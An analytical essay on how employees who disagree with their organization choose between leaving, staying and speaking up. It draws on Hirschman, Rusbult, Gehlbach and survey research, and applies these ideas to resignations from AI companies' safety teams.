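# Leaving or Speaking Up: What Staff Departures Reveal About an Organization, and the Case of AI Safety Teams

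## The choices open to an employee who disagrees

An employee who objects to what an organization is doing can stay and argue, stay and say nothing, leave without explaining, or leave and say why. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, left in May 2024, thanking his colleagues and expressing confidence in the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, left in September 2026, publicly warning that the companies building AI were putting everyone at risk, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

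Most of the vocabulary for this choice comes from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book by the economist Albert Hirschman about how firms, organizations and states recover from decline. Hirschman wrote about customers, members and citizens. Psych Safety, a website about speaking up at work, notes in its summary of the book that applying his ideas to staff is an extension. Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988) were among the researchers who made that extension. Their paper, *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, includes a fourth response, neglect, and draws partly on Rusbult's earlier research into close relationships.

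### The terms

*Exit* is leaving an organization because one objects to what it does. A programmer who resigns because her husband found work in another city has not exited, though her personnel file will look much the same. Rusbult and colleagues defined exit more broadly, to include transferring, looking for another job, and even thinking about quitting. That definition suits questionnaire research, where employees can report their thoughts, but someone outside the organization sees only that a person has left.

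*Voice* is any attempt to change what an organization does by speaking up, inside it or in public. Hirschman used the word for everything from faint grumbling to violent protest.

The writers define *loyalty* differently. For Hirschman it is an attachment that delays exit and makes voice more likely, so a member who cares about the club stays and complains at the annual meeting. Rusbult and colleagues used the word for waiting passively but optimistically for conditions to improve. In the Corporate Rebels blog post *from quiet to conscious quitting*, it means resigning yourself to the daily grind. A report that "loyal staff stayed" could therefore mean that they stayed and argued or that they stayed and kept quiet. Hirschman's sense is the more useful one to keep, because there is already another word for people who keep quiet.

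*Neglect* is staying while doing less and caring less. Rusbult and colleagues gave as examples reduced effort, chronic lateness, absences, personal business on company time and a rising error rate. They arranged their four responses along two dimensions, active against passive and constructive against destructive. Voice is active and constructive, exit is active and destructive, loyalty is passive and constructive, and neglect is passive and destructive. They used "destructive" to mean destructive of the tie between employee and employer, and they allowed that a worker's exit might be good for the worker or even for the firm. A resignation that led a company to repair a dangerous machine would still count as destructive.

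*Silence* is knowingly keeping back a concern that one could raise. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, describes it as withholding suggestions, worries and information about problems from people higher up. Someone who has noticed nothing wrong is not silent in this sense, but an observer cannot easily tell whether a quiet person has noticed a problem. In *Quiet quitting and the great resignation have a common cause*, Detert (2022), who studies courage at work, describes a classroom exercise that separates the two cases. Students pitch ideas to two actors playing senior executives, and the male actor makes demeaning remarks to his female colleague. About half the students never react. When Detert surveyed them right afterwards, more than three times as many had noticed the first remark as had said anything about it, so inattention does not explain why most of them stayed quiet.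 The experiment is small, by his own account, and a student in a simulation has less to lose than an employee.

Silence is also more than the absence of voice. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, a summary of a later review by Morrison, identifies the work of Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) as the review's most consequential finding. They combined a meta-analysis with a six-month panel study and found that voice depends most on whether people expect to have an effect, while silence depends most on whether they feel safe. If that is right, the same engineer may speak up freely about a badly designed form but say nothing about a forged one, and a company that receives many suggestions may still have many employees who are withholding concerns.

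### Stay or leave, speak or keep quiet

Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon (2018), in *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence*, point out that silence can go with either leaving or staying. Staff who have no say may walk out, while others stay, suffer quietly and hope for better. An employee who disagrees can therefore leave or stay, and can speak up or keep silent in either case, which gives four options.

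| | Speaks up | Keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays** | Voice: a nurse tells the ward manager that the night shift has too few staff, and turns up for the next one. | Silence, with or without neglect: a bookkeeper sees an invoice she believes to be false, files it and says nothing. |
| **Leaves** | Protest resignation: a teacher resigns and tells the local newspaper that the school altered exam marks. | Quiet exit: a cook who objects to the age of the meat takes another job and tells everyone he wanted a shorter commute. |

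A *protest resignation* is leaving and publicly giving the disagreement as the reason. A *quiet exit* is leaving over a disagreement without telling the public what it was. The employee may still have objected at length inside the organization. If a nurse argues with her manager for a year, loses, and leaves without a public explanation, her departure is a quiet exit, even though her manager knows why she left.

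People also move between cells. The cook may tell a reporter about the meat two years later. His case would then be one of *delayed voice*, a quiet exit followed by a public explanation after weeks, months or years. Any count of quiet exits is therefore provisional, because some people who left quietly will eventually speak publicly.

Outsiders don't see most of the cases in the top left cell, because people who stay usually object in private. Occasionally they object publicly, as when Coxon resigned and colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed his view. Nolan presents this as what set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones with similar warnings.

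*Quiet quitting*, despite its name, does not involve leaving the organization. *Job Satisfaction Mediates Associations of Change Fatigue, Organizational Support, and Work Overload*, a study of healthcare workers, states that quiet quitters remain in their jobs but limit their effort, and need not intend to leave. This is a mild form of neglect. Rusbult and colleagues counted lateness and absence as neglect, whereas *The psychological architecture of employee disengagement* confines quiet quitting to people who meet their formal duties and deliberately withhold anything extra. Delery (2026), in *Beyond Burnout*, a synthesis of 11 recent studies, likewise starts from employees who do what the job formally requires. Quiet quitters need not object to the organization's conduct. They may be worried about pay or job security, or simply lack energy. Surveys of quiet quitting therefore provide little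 evidence about quiet exit.

### How far a complaint travels

Employees who disagree can voice their concerns to a narrower or wider audience. A chemist who thinks a pressure valve at her plant is unsafe can tell her manager, raise it with the whole staff, write to the safety regulator or call a newspaper. At each step the audience grows, her employer loses some control over what happens next, and the risk to her generally increases. Detert writes that people hold back because they fear losing their job or career, exclusion by colleagues, psychological pain and physical harm. He notes that about three-quarters of American workers are "at will" employees, whom an employer can dismiss for nearly any reason or none. In a survey he has run online since 2018, workers reported taking even the first step, confronting their bosses or other superiors about illegal, unethical or otherwise inappropriate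 behavior, only roughly one-third of the time.

Researchers disagree about which of these steps count as "voice". Rusbult and colleagues included all of them, from a talk with a supervisor to help from a union to whistle-blowing. Morrison's later definition, as Psych Safety reports it, is deliberately narrower. It covers only informal, voluntary communication upwards that aims at improvement, which leaves out talk among peers and whistle-blowing to outsiders. Two studies of voice may therefore have counted different acts. Morrison also concedes that the standard questionnaires do not ask about raising misconduct, harassment or fraud. As a result, this research has revealed little about cases in which people knew of something serious and kept quiet.

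### How much a public explanation gives away

A person who leaves and speaks publicly still chooses how much to say. Suppose the chemist resigns. She might write that she is looking forward to work that lets her sleep at night. This is a *hint*, which suggests a disagreement without naming it and which she can later deny. She might write that the managers put output ahead of safety. This is a *general judgement*, and readers have to trust her to accept it, since two honest people could judge the same plant differently. Or she might write that the valve failed its pressure test on 4 May and that the managers restarted the line on 5 May without repeating the test. This is a *checkable fact*, because an inspector who doesn't trust her can still ask for the test log.

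A useful test of a statement is whether a stranger who distrusts the speaker could find out if it is true. Some statements pass only in part. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), Coxon used his resignation message to accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The accusation of racing is a general judgement. The claim about his colleagues' beliefs is partly checkable because one can ask them, and some have confirmed that they hold this belief, though the belief itself could be mistaken.

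Public attention does not follow this scale. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public concern about AI risk in the days after Coxon's post, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. His post drew that attention by expressing a judgement. A dull claim about a test log, with a date attached, would give an investigator more to work with but might well go unnoticed. The person who makes it also runs a larger legal risk, since checkable facts about an employer are very often confidential.

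### Safety teams and what they may say

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and its *safety team* is the staff whose job is to find and reduce the dangers of those models. Its members test whether a new model would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, study whether it pursues aims its makers did not intend, and, as Barrett (2026) puts it in *AI safety shake-up*, build the guardrails. Much of what they learn concerns models that few people outside the company have used, and the company decides how much of it to publish. Outsiders cannot freely inspect an unreleased model, as an engineer could inspect a doubtful bridge, because it sits on the developer's own computers. Outside testers and journalists supply some information, but they see only what the company shows them or what someone inside passes on. In *Being a pain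 in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that holding the companies to account requires staff who object loudly inside and who sometimes quit and speak in public, since governments will often have no time to act and the companies are afraid of losing the talent they need. Wiblin writes as a campaigner, but one can accept that outsiders depend on these employees for early news of danger without sharing his opinion of the companies.

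Some departing employees have signed a *non-disparagement agreement*, a contract in which they promise not to criticize their former employer, typically in return for money such as severance pay. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which protects secrets, it can bar criticism that rests entirely on public facts. Some also forbid any mention of the agreement itself. Because these agreements still allow praise, a contented employee and one barred from criticizing the employer can post the same farewell message, and readers cannot tell from the wording which is which.

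Two terms from statistics help outsiders work out what they can learn when someone who knows more than they do leaves. The *base rate* is how often something ordinarily happens, in this case how many people would have left the team that year anyway, for better pay, a new city or a rest. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is if one explanation is true than if another is. If an unexplained resignation is twice as probable at a company that is ignoring a danger as at one that is not, the ratio is 2, and the resignation is mild evidence that the company is ignoring a danger. If it is equally probable at both, the ratio is 1, and the resignation is no evidence either way, even if the person was senior and left suddenly.

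## What theory says about leaving and speaking up

The value of an unexplained resignation as evidence depends on why people leave, and on why someone who leaves over a disagreement would keep it to herself. Hirschman's 1970 book addresses both questions. According to Psych Safety, it grew from a single paragraph about the Nigerian railways, which ran badly even though competition from lorries should have forced them to improve. Hirschman argued that the lorries had taken away the customers most likely to complain. The railway managers could fall back on public money, so they felt the lost fares less than a private company would have, and now they heard fewer complaints as well.

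From this he developed a series of linked claims about how news of decline reaches the people in charge. He supported them with examples but did not test them. He was not writing about employees, so it is unclear whether each claim also holds for staff.

### What leaving and speaking tell the managers

A dissatisfied customer can leave without asking permission or having an argument, but leaving conveys little about what went wrong. A baker who loses a tenth of her customers can tell from her takings that there is a problem, but not whether it is the bread, the price or the new roundabout. Hirschman also thought that exit could come too fast to help. If all the customers leave in the same month, the baker is bankrupt before she finds the fault, so she does best when some leave quickly and others stay while she recovers.

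Voice is harder than exit because complaining takes time and nerve, may sour a friendly relationship, and achieves nothing if nobody listens. People therefore consider how much influence they are likely to have before they complain. But the baker learns far more from a complaint than from a lost customer, because the customer can say that the loaves have been raw in the middle since she changed ovens.

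The contrast between leaving and speaking up is less sharp among employees. Resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than changing bakers, since the leaver gives up a salary, colleagues and sometimes shares she does not yet fully own. She can also tell her manager exactly why she is leaving, so the organization may know her reasons even if the public does not.

### Why an easy exit weakens voice

Hirschman gave two reasons why people who can leave easily complain less. The first is that they get no practice. People judge whether complaining is worthwhile by how hard it was and what it achieved in the past, but much of the skill lies in finding easier and more effective ways to do it. Nurses who can easily get a job at another hospital may never discover that a joint letter to the board would have got them another nurse on the night shift.

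The other reason is that a fall in quality can drive out the people who care most about it. When a price rises, the first customers to leave are those who barely thought the product worth buying, but a fall in quality hurts some customers more than others. Suppose two parents have children at the same state school. Ana values the teaching there at 10 and could get 7 from a private school after paying the fees. Ben values it at 4 and could get 1. Then the good science teachers retire. Ana's valuation drops to 5, while Ben, who never cared much about science, drops only to 3.5. Ana moves her child and Ben doesn't, so the school loses the parent who would have complained more. Hirschman argues that this happened to public schools, where the parents who cared most about quality were the first to leave for private ones.

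Hirschman stated that the argument holds only if there is something better to go to, even at a higher price. If every hospital in the region is short of staff at night, the nurse who minds most gains nothing by moving, and she may well stay and complain more than anyone else. Whether someone can leave also depends on savings, visas and children's schools, which have little to do with how strongly they object to the night shift. An engineer who is very worried but needs her employer's sponsorship to stay in the country may stay longer than a mildly worried colleague who doesn't. Among employees, then, "the most concerned leave first" is at best a tendency. Where it does hold, complaints will fall after a wave of departures whether or not the managers have fixed anything.

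Managers can also use members' freedom to leave as an argument against internal democracy, since anyone who dislikes how the leaders decide things can go. Hirschman observed that organizations seem to resist internal democracy more easily when members are free to leave, and he credited the political theorist Michael Walzer with prompting the observation.

### Threats and loyalty

Easy exit can also make voice stronger. A manager has more reason to listen to an engineer who could leave next week than to one who plainly can't, as long as losing her would hurt. Hirschman held that voice works better when people could leave, even if nobody mentions leaving. This is in tension with the claim that easy exit weakens voice, and he did not fully work out when each effect is stronger.

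Loyalty is his partial answer, because it delays exit and gives people time to try voice. But someone with no attachment to the firm leaves before complaining, and someone who everyone knows will never leave can't press for change by threatening to go. An organization that needs correcting therefore needs employees who badly want to stay but might still leave.

Leaders can interfere with both leaving and speaking up. Gangs and totalitarian parties punish both, and so lose two ways of learning that something has gone wrong. A subtler method is to give dissent an official role. Hirschman's example was the Johnson administration, where colleagues regularly heard out a doubter about Vietnam as the appointed devil's advocate. They always knew roughly what he would say and could then discount it.

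### When the harm follows the leaver

In the examples so far, leaving has solved the leaver's own problem. The cook who objects to the age of the meat can stop eating at the restaurant. But if the chemist who worries about the pressure valve lives downwind of the plant, the valve can still kill her after she resigns. Hirschman wrote of public goods and "public evils", which affect people whether or not they belong to the organization that produces them. A person can stop helping to produce a public evil but still has to live with it, so full exit is impossible. Someone who believes, as Coxon does, that AI could kill everyone can't expect to escape that danger by changing jobs.

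Hirschman concluded that a member may sensibly stay in an organization she has come to dislike, because she expects it to get worse without her and would still suffer the result. He also concluded that if she leaves, she has reason to keep objecting from outside. Her choice then depends mostly on where she can fight the policy more effectively.

The argument establishes that the chemist has as much reason to want the valve repaired after resigning as she had before. Everyone else in the town has that reason too, so it can't on its own oblige her to speak or do anything else in particular. She also needs to think that a statement would do some good, and that the good would outweigh the harm to her. Unlike her neighbours, she has seen the test result, but if the local paper has already printed it, her statement adds only her name. The case for speaking is therefore strongest for leavers who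 know something that outsiders can't learn any other way, and they very often have the most confidentiality clauses to worry about.

The chemist's case for staying depends on whether she gets anything done inside. If her manager has ignored six memos, the chance to write a seventh is a poor reason to stay, and she should also weigh what her own work contributes to the plant. A bigger problem is that her reason to stay and prevent the worst grows stronger as the plant becomes more dangerous, so if she follows it she will never leave, however bad things get. Hirschman, thinking of the officials who stayed silent over Vietnam, saw that this reasoning can disguise opportunism. To guard against that, she could decide beforehand what would count as failure, such as a second restart without a pressure test, and leave if it happens.

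Quiet exit looks odd on this argument, because the quiet leaver still lives with the harm and has given up her influence inside without using any outside. It can still make sense if her leaving itself does some good, because she is hard to replace or because it alarms the managers, or if she would lose too much by speaking up. This last explanation depends least on thinking well of the managers, and the arithmetic at the end of this section suggests that it can explain much of why people leave quietly.

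### East Germany in 1989

Hirschman's interest in people who leave was partly personal. Heins (2020) quotes him writing in 1974 about the young Jews who, like him, emigrated from Germany after Hitler took power and left a weakened community behind. He wrote that the true origin of the book might be "a carefully repressed sense of guilt". He thought the guilt was intellectually absurd, since by then no one could have protested effectively whether they left or stayed. By the same reasoning, leaving weakens voice only where people could have had some influence by staying and speaking up.

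A German case also led him to revise the theory. For most of its forty years, the communist German Democratic Republic seemed to fit the 1970 book well. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, by the political scientist Gehlbach (2006), describes the background. East Germans who reached the West automatically became West German citizens and kept their language and culture, and at least 10,000 a year got there even after the regime built the Berlin Wall. Protest at home was dangerous, as the violent suppression of the 1953 uprising had shown, and dissidents had no institution to support them as the Catholic Church did in Poland. The regime also pushed some of its loudest opponents to emigrate. East Germany stayed quiet while discontent broke out periodically in neighbouring countries.

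In 1989 Hungary opened its border with the West, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. Those who stayed held mass protests in the major cities. The Wall fell, the government and opposition began talks on 7 December, and they soon agreed on free elections. In 1970 Hirschman had treated private emigration and public protest mainly as alternatives, which implied that the departures would weaken protest. Hirschman (1993) concluded that the two had combined to bring the regime down.

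He argued that people who saw the state fail to stop a mass flight concluded that its authority had declined in general, and that perhaps it would not shoot demonstrators either. Gehlbach adds that, because people could not talk openly under communism, they may not have known how unhappy their neighbours were until the neighbours left. Either way, departures made protest look safer to those who remained. Some of them also cared about eastern Germany, even if not about its government, and the exodus seems to have pushed them to speak up.

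Departures can encourage protest only up to a point. Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003) compared East German counties and municipalities and found that protest rose with emigration where emigration was low and fell with it where emigration was high. Past some point, too few people are left to march. Pfaff's *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006) develops a theory of how leaving and speaking up affect collective action.

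How far this applies to a workplace depends on whether colleagues can tell why people leave. In the summer of 1989, East Germans knew why a family had abandoned its flat and driven to Hungary. When an engineer resigns with a friendly farewell that gives no reason, her colleagues may know why she left or may have to guess. A quiet exit therefore encourages the remaining staff much less, and may even discourage them if they think she tried to change things and failed.

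### A formal model of the two

Gehlbach wrote his model partly because scholars were using the word "voice" to mean too many things. One group said that mobility reduces voice, and another pointed out that the most mobile people, such as owners of capital, often get the most attention from governments. His model has two players, the members of an organization and its leader. He calls them citizens and the state but intends the model for any organization whose members can leave. He assumes that the members are identical and that everyone knows everyone's preferences.

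They disagree over a policy, *x*, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Members receive *x* and the leader receives 1 − *x*. If the members leave, they get *a* and the leader gets *b*. (Gehlbach uses different letters, which would clash with a later example.) He assumes that *a* + *b* is less than 1, so there is always some policy that both sides prefer to a departure. The game has three steps.

1. The members decide whether to pay a cost, *w*, to organize. This is what voice means in the model.
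2. If they have organized, they bargain with the leader and split equally whatever both sides gain by avoiding a departure. If they haven't, the leader makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.
3. The members stay or leave.

Working backwards gives the solution. Unorganized members will accept anything at least as good as leaving, so the leader offers them exactly *a*. Organized members get *a* plus half of the gain from staying together, for a total of (1 + *a* − *b*)/2. Members organize if the cost of doing so, *w*, is less than the difference between these two amounts, (1 − *a* − *b*)/2.

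Hirschman's two claims about exit are compatible, because an attractive alternative discourages people from finding a voice but strengthens the voice of those who already have one. A higher *a* makes organizing less likely, because members can get a decent offer without the trouble. Once they have organized, however, it gets them a better policy.

The condition also implies that members are more likely to organize when their leaving would hurt the leader more (when *b* is low), which Hirschman had not stressed. Gehlbach points to Russia in the 1990s, where many workers quietly accepted long delays in being paid. The worst delays were at employers who dominated the local job market and had little to fear from workers quitting, so the workers could expect little from bargaining.

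The table puts invented numbers into his formulas, with the cost of organizing fixed at 0.25.

| | Members' payoff from leaving (*a*) | Leader's payoff if they leave (*b*) | Policy if unorganized | Policy if organized | Do they organize? | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is unattractive | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Leaving becomes attractive | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | No | 0.4 |
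| The leader also can't do without them | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.7 |

In the top two rows, members are better off when leaving becomes more attractive. They get 0.4 instead of 0.25, which is 0.5 less the 0.25 they used up on organizing. But the policy is worse for them. If that policy is how often a plant tests its valves, the change hurts the town even though the staff gain. Gehlbach's model does not include the town as a player, which is a serious omission when the harm goes beyond the members.

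Leaders in the model always gain by making it harder for members to speak up. An attractive alternative elsewhere has mixed effects for leaders, because it keeps members from organizing but also forces leaders to offer them more. The East German regime kept protest risky while helping its most troublesome critics to leave. Severance pay that comes with a non-disparagement agreement has a similar structure, since it makes leaving more attractive and speaking afterwards more costly.

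Two of the model's assumptions matter here. The first is that the leader knows exactly what it takes to keep the members. The leader provides it, so nobody leaves in the model's solution. Explaining real resignations requires something the model lacks, such as a leader who misjudges the staff or members who differ from one another. Gehlbach acknowledges this and warns that one learns little from counting exits and complaints without also looking at the resulting policy. The second assumption, which he calls the key one in his analysis, is that members organize whenever doing so would benefit them as a group. Many real groups fail to organize even then.

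### Objections to the framework

Critics' longest-running complaint is that loyalty is vague. The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that loyalty normally means a commitment to improving a group, and that mere reluctance to leave may just enable people to "suffer in silence". Gehlbach replies that loyalty can act either as a tax on exit, which lowers *a*, or as a subsidy to voice, which lowers *w*. In the middle row of the table, a tax that cuts *a* from 0.4 to 0.2 gets the members to organize but leaves them with 0.25 instead of 0.4. A subsidy that cuts *w* from 0.25 to 0.1 also gets them to organize, and leaves them with 0.5. So loyalty may lead members to speak up in both cases but benefit them only in the second. Gehlbach suggests that an observer could in principle tell the two apart by how well the leaders treat their loyal members. The distinction makes the concept clearer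 but weakens Hirschman's account, because his version of loyalty was the tax.

Critics can also object that leaving and speaking up are not alternatives, because people do both. Some resign in protest, for example, and in 1989 both happened on a large scale, though some people left while others spoke. The best answer is to treat whether to stay and whether to speak as separate decisions, as the four options set out earlier do. Hirschman's theory then becomes a set of claims about how the ease of leaving affects the chance of speaking up, and vice versa. Gehlbach's model takes roughly this approach, since members who have organized can still leave.

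Gehlbach reports that Keith Dowding and colleagues, reviewing three decades of research in 2000, were disappointed by the empirical support for Hirschman's claims. Later tests on customers have been more favorable. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, showed that in theory more competition could raise or lower the number of complaints, then found considerable support for Hirschman's conjecture in data on local telephone service. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, built a different model, in which customers are more likely to complain in markets with few competitors, and tested it on tweets to major American airlines. Neither result transfers easily to staff, because a passenger who tweets about a late flight risks nothing and can still buy a ticket from the airline.

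A different kind of objection is that the framework neglects the individual. *Exit, voice, and ethics* (1991) starts from Hirschman's premise that exit and voice serve mainly to improve the well-being of organizations rather than individuals, and examines the ethical implications. Even if the chemist's public resignation would help the plant recover, that does not settle whether she can afford to resign.

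### When does a leaver speak? An illustration

Suppose a woman has left an organization because of a danger she saw there, and is deciding whether to say so publicly. Let *q* be the chance that her speaking changes the outcome, *V* the value she puts on that change, and *C* her private cost in legal bills, lost shares and worse job prospects. She speaks if *q* × *V* is greater than *C*. The figures that follow are invented.

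Suppose *V* is 10 million dollars, *C* is 200,000 dollars and *q* is 1%. Speaking up then has an expected value to her of 100,000 dollars and costs twice that, so she keeps quiet. She would speak up only if *q* were above 2%. She values the change at fifty times what speaking up would cost, but from outside her silence looks the same as that of someone who left for a shorter commute.

Now suppose that five people leave over the same danger, and that *q* rises to 5% if all of them speak. Speaking is then worth 500,000 dollars to each of them and still costs each 200,000, so each would sign a joint letter that goes out only if all five sign.

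Without the joint letter, each has to consider what her own statement adds. The table shows her payoff in dollars under two assumptions about how *q* grows.

| | The other four speak | The other four keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| She speaks | +300,000 | −100,000 |
| She keeps quiet, and each speaker adds one percentage point to *q* | +400,000 | 0 |
| She keeps quiet, and *q* stays at 1% unless all five speak | +100,000 | 0 |

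If each speaker adds one percentage point to the chance, each of the five does better by keeping quiet, whatever the others do. If the other four speak, the chance reaches 4% without her, and she saves her 200,000. All five reason this way, so nobody speaks, and each misses out on the 300,000 she would have gained if they had all spoken.

If speaking up has a real effect only when all five do it, no one is tempted to leave it to the others, because once four have spoken, the last does better by joining them. The problem is then trust, since whoever goes first can expect to gain only if she thinks there is more than a 25% chance that all the others will follow. If they don't, she has suffered the consequences of a statement that did very little. Each would rather see what the rest do first, and she loses nothing by waiting as long as the danger isn't pressing.

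The cost of speaking may also fall after the first statement, because the first speaker attracts the lawyers and reporters. If *C* is 200,000 for the first speaker and 80,000 for each later one, then even at a *q* of 1% they would all be willing to speak second, but none would speak first.

Which case is most realistic depends on what the leavers have to say. A general judgement has to be taken on trust, so it matters how many people make it, but a checkable fact needs only one person to state it. Suppose that one leaver can bring *q* to 5% by publishing the date of the failed valve test, and that further statements add nothing. She publishes the date if only she knows it, but if others know it too, each hopes that someone else will. Assume that they decide independently and all speak with the same probability, set so that each does equally well by speaking or waiting. The chance that nobody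 speaks is then 16% with two people and about 32% with five, so the fact is less likely to come out when more people know it.

The rule leaves out some things a real leaver would consider. Speaking could make matters worse by hardening the managers' position or ending the careers of friends who are still inside, which in effect makes *q* negative. Someone who thinks the danger could kill her family might put *V* so high that even a tiny *q* justifies speaking at almost any *C*. If she still keeps quiet, she probably thinks speaking is useless or harmful, or isn't deciding by this sort of calculation. Her former employer can also raise *C* directly with a non-disparagement agreement. If the agreement also keeps leavers from criticizing the employer to one another, five people who left for the same reason may never find out that there are enough of them for a joint letter.

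## Surveys of dissatisfied employees

Hirschman gave no figures for how many unhappy employees leave and how many complain. Psychologists began trying to measure this in the early 1980s, mostly by giving questionnaires to students and workers. They asked mostly about poor pay, dull work and arbitrary supervisors, and seldom about anything like the chemist's pressure valve. Their results therefore apply to employees with moral objections only as far as those employees behave like people with ordinary complaints about their jobs.

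### Four responses and what predicts them

Dan Farrell, who often wrote with Rusbult, introduced neglect to the study of work in 1983, a year after Rusbult's research on couples had introduced the category. Farrell used multidimensional scaling, which turns judgements of similarity into a map, to place things that dissatisfied employees do, such as quitting, arriving late or talking to a supervisor. Roberts (2004), in *Personality and Work Situational Predictors of Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, reports that behaviors of the same kind lay closer to one another than to behaviors in neighboring categories, and that the two dimensions described earlier, activity and constructiveness, were enough to arrange them. The map supports the four categories but can't be used to predict which one an employee will choose.

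In a 1988 study, Rusbult and colleagues expected three things to affect how dissatisfied employees respond. The first was how satisfied an employee had been before the trouble started. The second was her investment in the job, meaning what she would lose by leaving, such as years of service, unvested pension money, training that no other employer values, or friends at work. The third was the quality of her alternatives, such as another job or the chance to stop working. They predicted that previously satisfied and invested employees would speak up or wait patiently, and that employees with good alternatives would act, either by complaining or by leaving.

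In the first of three tests, 128 psychology students each read about an employee whose supervisor had begun to give arbitrary and inconsistent instructions, then rated on a nine-point scale how they would react in the employee's place. In some versions of the story the employee had an attractive offer elsewhere, and in others a poor one. The average rating for exit was 5.65 with the attractive offer and 2.44 with the poor one. The gap for voice was much smaller, 6.75 against 6.21.

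For the second test, the researchers mailed questionnaires to 864 union members at a large communications company, and 473 replied. The table shows how much of the variation among members the three predictors together explained (adjusted R²).

| Response | Share of differences explained | Members more inclined to it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | 33.5% | The dissatisfied, those with little invested, those with good alternatives |
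| Voice | 8.2% | Those with a lot invested, those with good alternatives |
| Loyalty (waiting patiently) | 12.3% | The satisfied |
| Neglect | 2.5% | The dissatisfied, those with little invested |

A personnel manager who knew all three things about a worker could guess reasonably well whether she was tempted to leave, but only slightly better than chance whether she would complain.

In the third study, 80 students spent two hours in a mock newsroom decoding reporters' shorthand. The work got harder each session and the supervisor's written comments got ruder, ending with "Are you awake!" On a seven-point scale, the students' inclination to leave rose from 3.08 to 3.91 over three sessions and their inclination to speak up rose from 3.58 to 4.35, while patience fell. At the end, each student chose one of four memos to send to the supervisor. Twenty-four asked for a transfer, 23 asked to discuss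 changes, 20 said they had lost enthusiasm, and 13 said they were happy to carry on. The memo choice was the closest the paper came to measuring actual behavior, and Rusbult and colleagues conceded that none of their three studies had really done so.

In all three tests, people with good alternatives were more inclined to speak up as well as to leave. This favors Hirschman's claim that the possibility of leaving strengthens voice over his claim that an easy exit weakens it. But a two-hour session or a single questionnaire can't settle the matter, because the lack of practice in complaining that he expected would take years to show up.

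### Why voice is harder to predict

The questionnaires are part of the trouble. Researchers measure each response to dissatisfaction with several questions and score how well the answers agree. A score of 1 is perfect, and they usually want at least 0.7. Roberts reports scores from 0.41 to 0.77 for the voice and loyalty questions in earlier studies. Rusbult and colleagues had a sensible explanation for the weak agreement on voice. Someone who means to quit has probably also looked at other jobs, but someone who talks to her supervisor won't necessarily go to the union or blow the whistle.

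Mariët Hagedoorn and colleagues (1999) therefore split voice into two kinds. Considerate voice means looking for a solution that suits both sides, and aggressive voice means trying to win the argument. In the older studies, an engineer who quietly worked out a new testing schedule with her manager and one who shouted at him in a meeting would both have scored high on voice. The answers within each set of questions were consistent, with scores above 0.8. According to Roberts, employees who were satisfied with their supervisor were more inclined to considerate voice (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match) and less inclined to aggressive voice (−0.42) or exit (−0.44).

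Roberts also ran her own online survey of 156 professionals, among them lawyers, teachers and nurses. Personality predicted neglect and both kinds of voice better than the work situation did, while the work situation better predicted exit and loyalty. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a leaver who speaks out and one who doesn't may know the same things and differ mainly in temperament.

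Michael Withey and William Cooper (1989) chose predictors closer to what people weigh when deciding whether to leave. They asked graduate students and accountants about the drawbacks of each response, its chance of working, and how attractive the workplace was. They too found exit easier to predict than voice. Roberts adds that people who believed they controlled what happened to them were more inclined to voice and less inclined to exit, loyalty or neglect.

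In 1992 Farrell and Rusbult pooled five studies that used the four categories and found fairly consistent support for the model's predictions. One of the five, Rusbult and Lowery's *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, applied the model to a 1979 survey of American federal employees and found that satisfaction and investment encouraged voice and loyalty and discouraged exit and neglect. The studies used methods ranging from laboratory tasks to repeated surveys, which strengthens the case for the model. But Farrell or Rusbult worked on all five, so the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

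Some surveys come a little closer to measuring disagreement about an organization's conduct. Turnley and Feldman (1999), in *The Impact of Psychological Contract Violations on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, asked more than 800 managers about psychological contracts, the promises that employees believe their employer has made to them. Managers who thought the employer had broken its promises were more inclined to leave, complain and neglect their work, and were less loyal. Good alternative jobs made these managers more likely to leave but had no comparable effect on whether they complained.

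A broken promise about promotion is still a wrong done to the employee herself, but the chemist's complaint is about a danger to the town. She might have that complaint while being content with her pay, her boss and her prospects. Rusbult's model would then count her as satisfied and predict that she stays and speaks up. It cannot represent a satisfied employee who resigns on principle.

Giving people a voice does not necessarily keep them. The economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff had argued that unions reduce quitting because they give workers a way to complain. Delery, Gupta and colleagues tested this on trucking companies in *Unionization, Compensation, and Voice Effects on Quits and Retention*, using actual quit rates rather than intentions to quit. Unionized companies lost fewer drivers and had stronger arrangements for hearing complaints. But once the researchers allowed for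 pay and benefits, the link between unions and quitting was no longer significant, and the complaint arrangements explained nothing further. The drivers seem to have stayed for the pay and benefits, so a low quit rate at a company that pays well is poor evidence that its staff feel heard.

### Do people go quiet before they leave?

In *Quitting before leaving*, Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008) studied 499 restaurant managers to see whether deciding to leave changes how much people say while they are still there. They measured "voice", meaning suggestions for improvement made to people higher up, and separated attachment to the organization from detachment, which they measured as the intention to leave. Managers who intended to leave spoke up less. Much of this was linked to poor treatment by their own superiors, which made them readier to leave.

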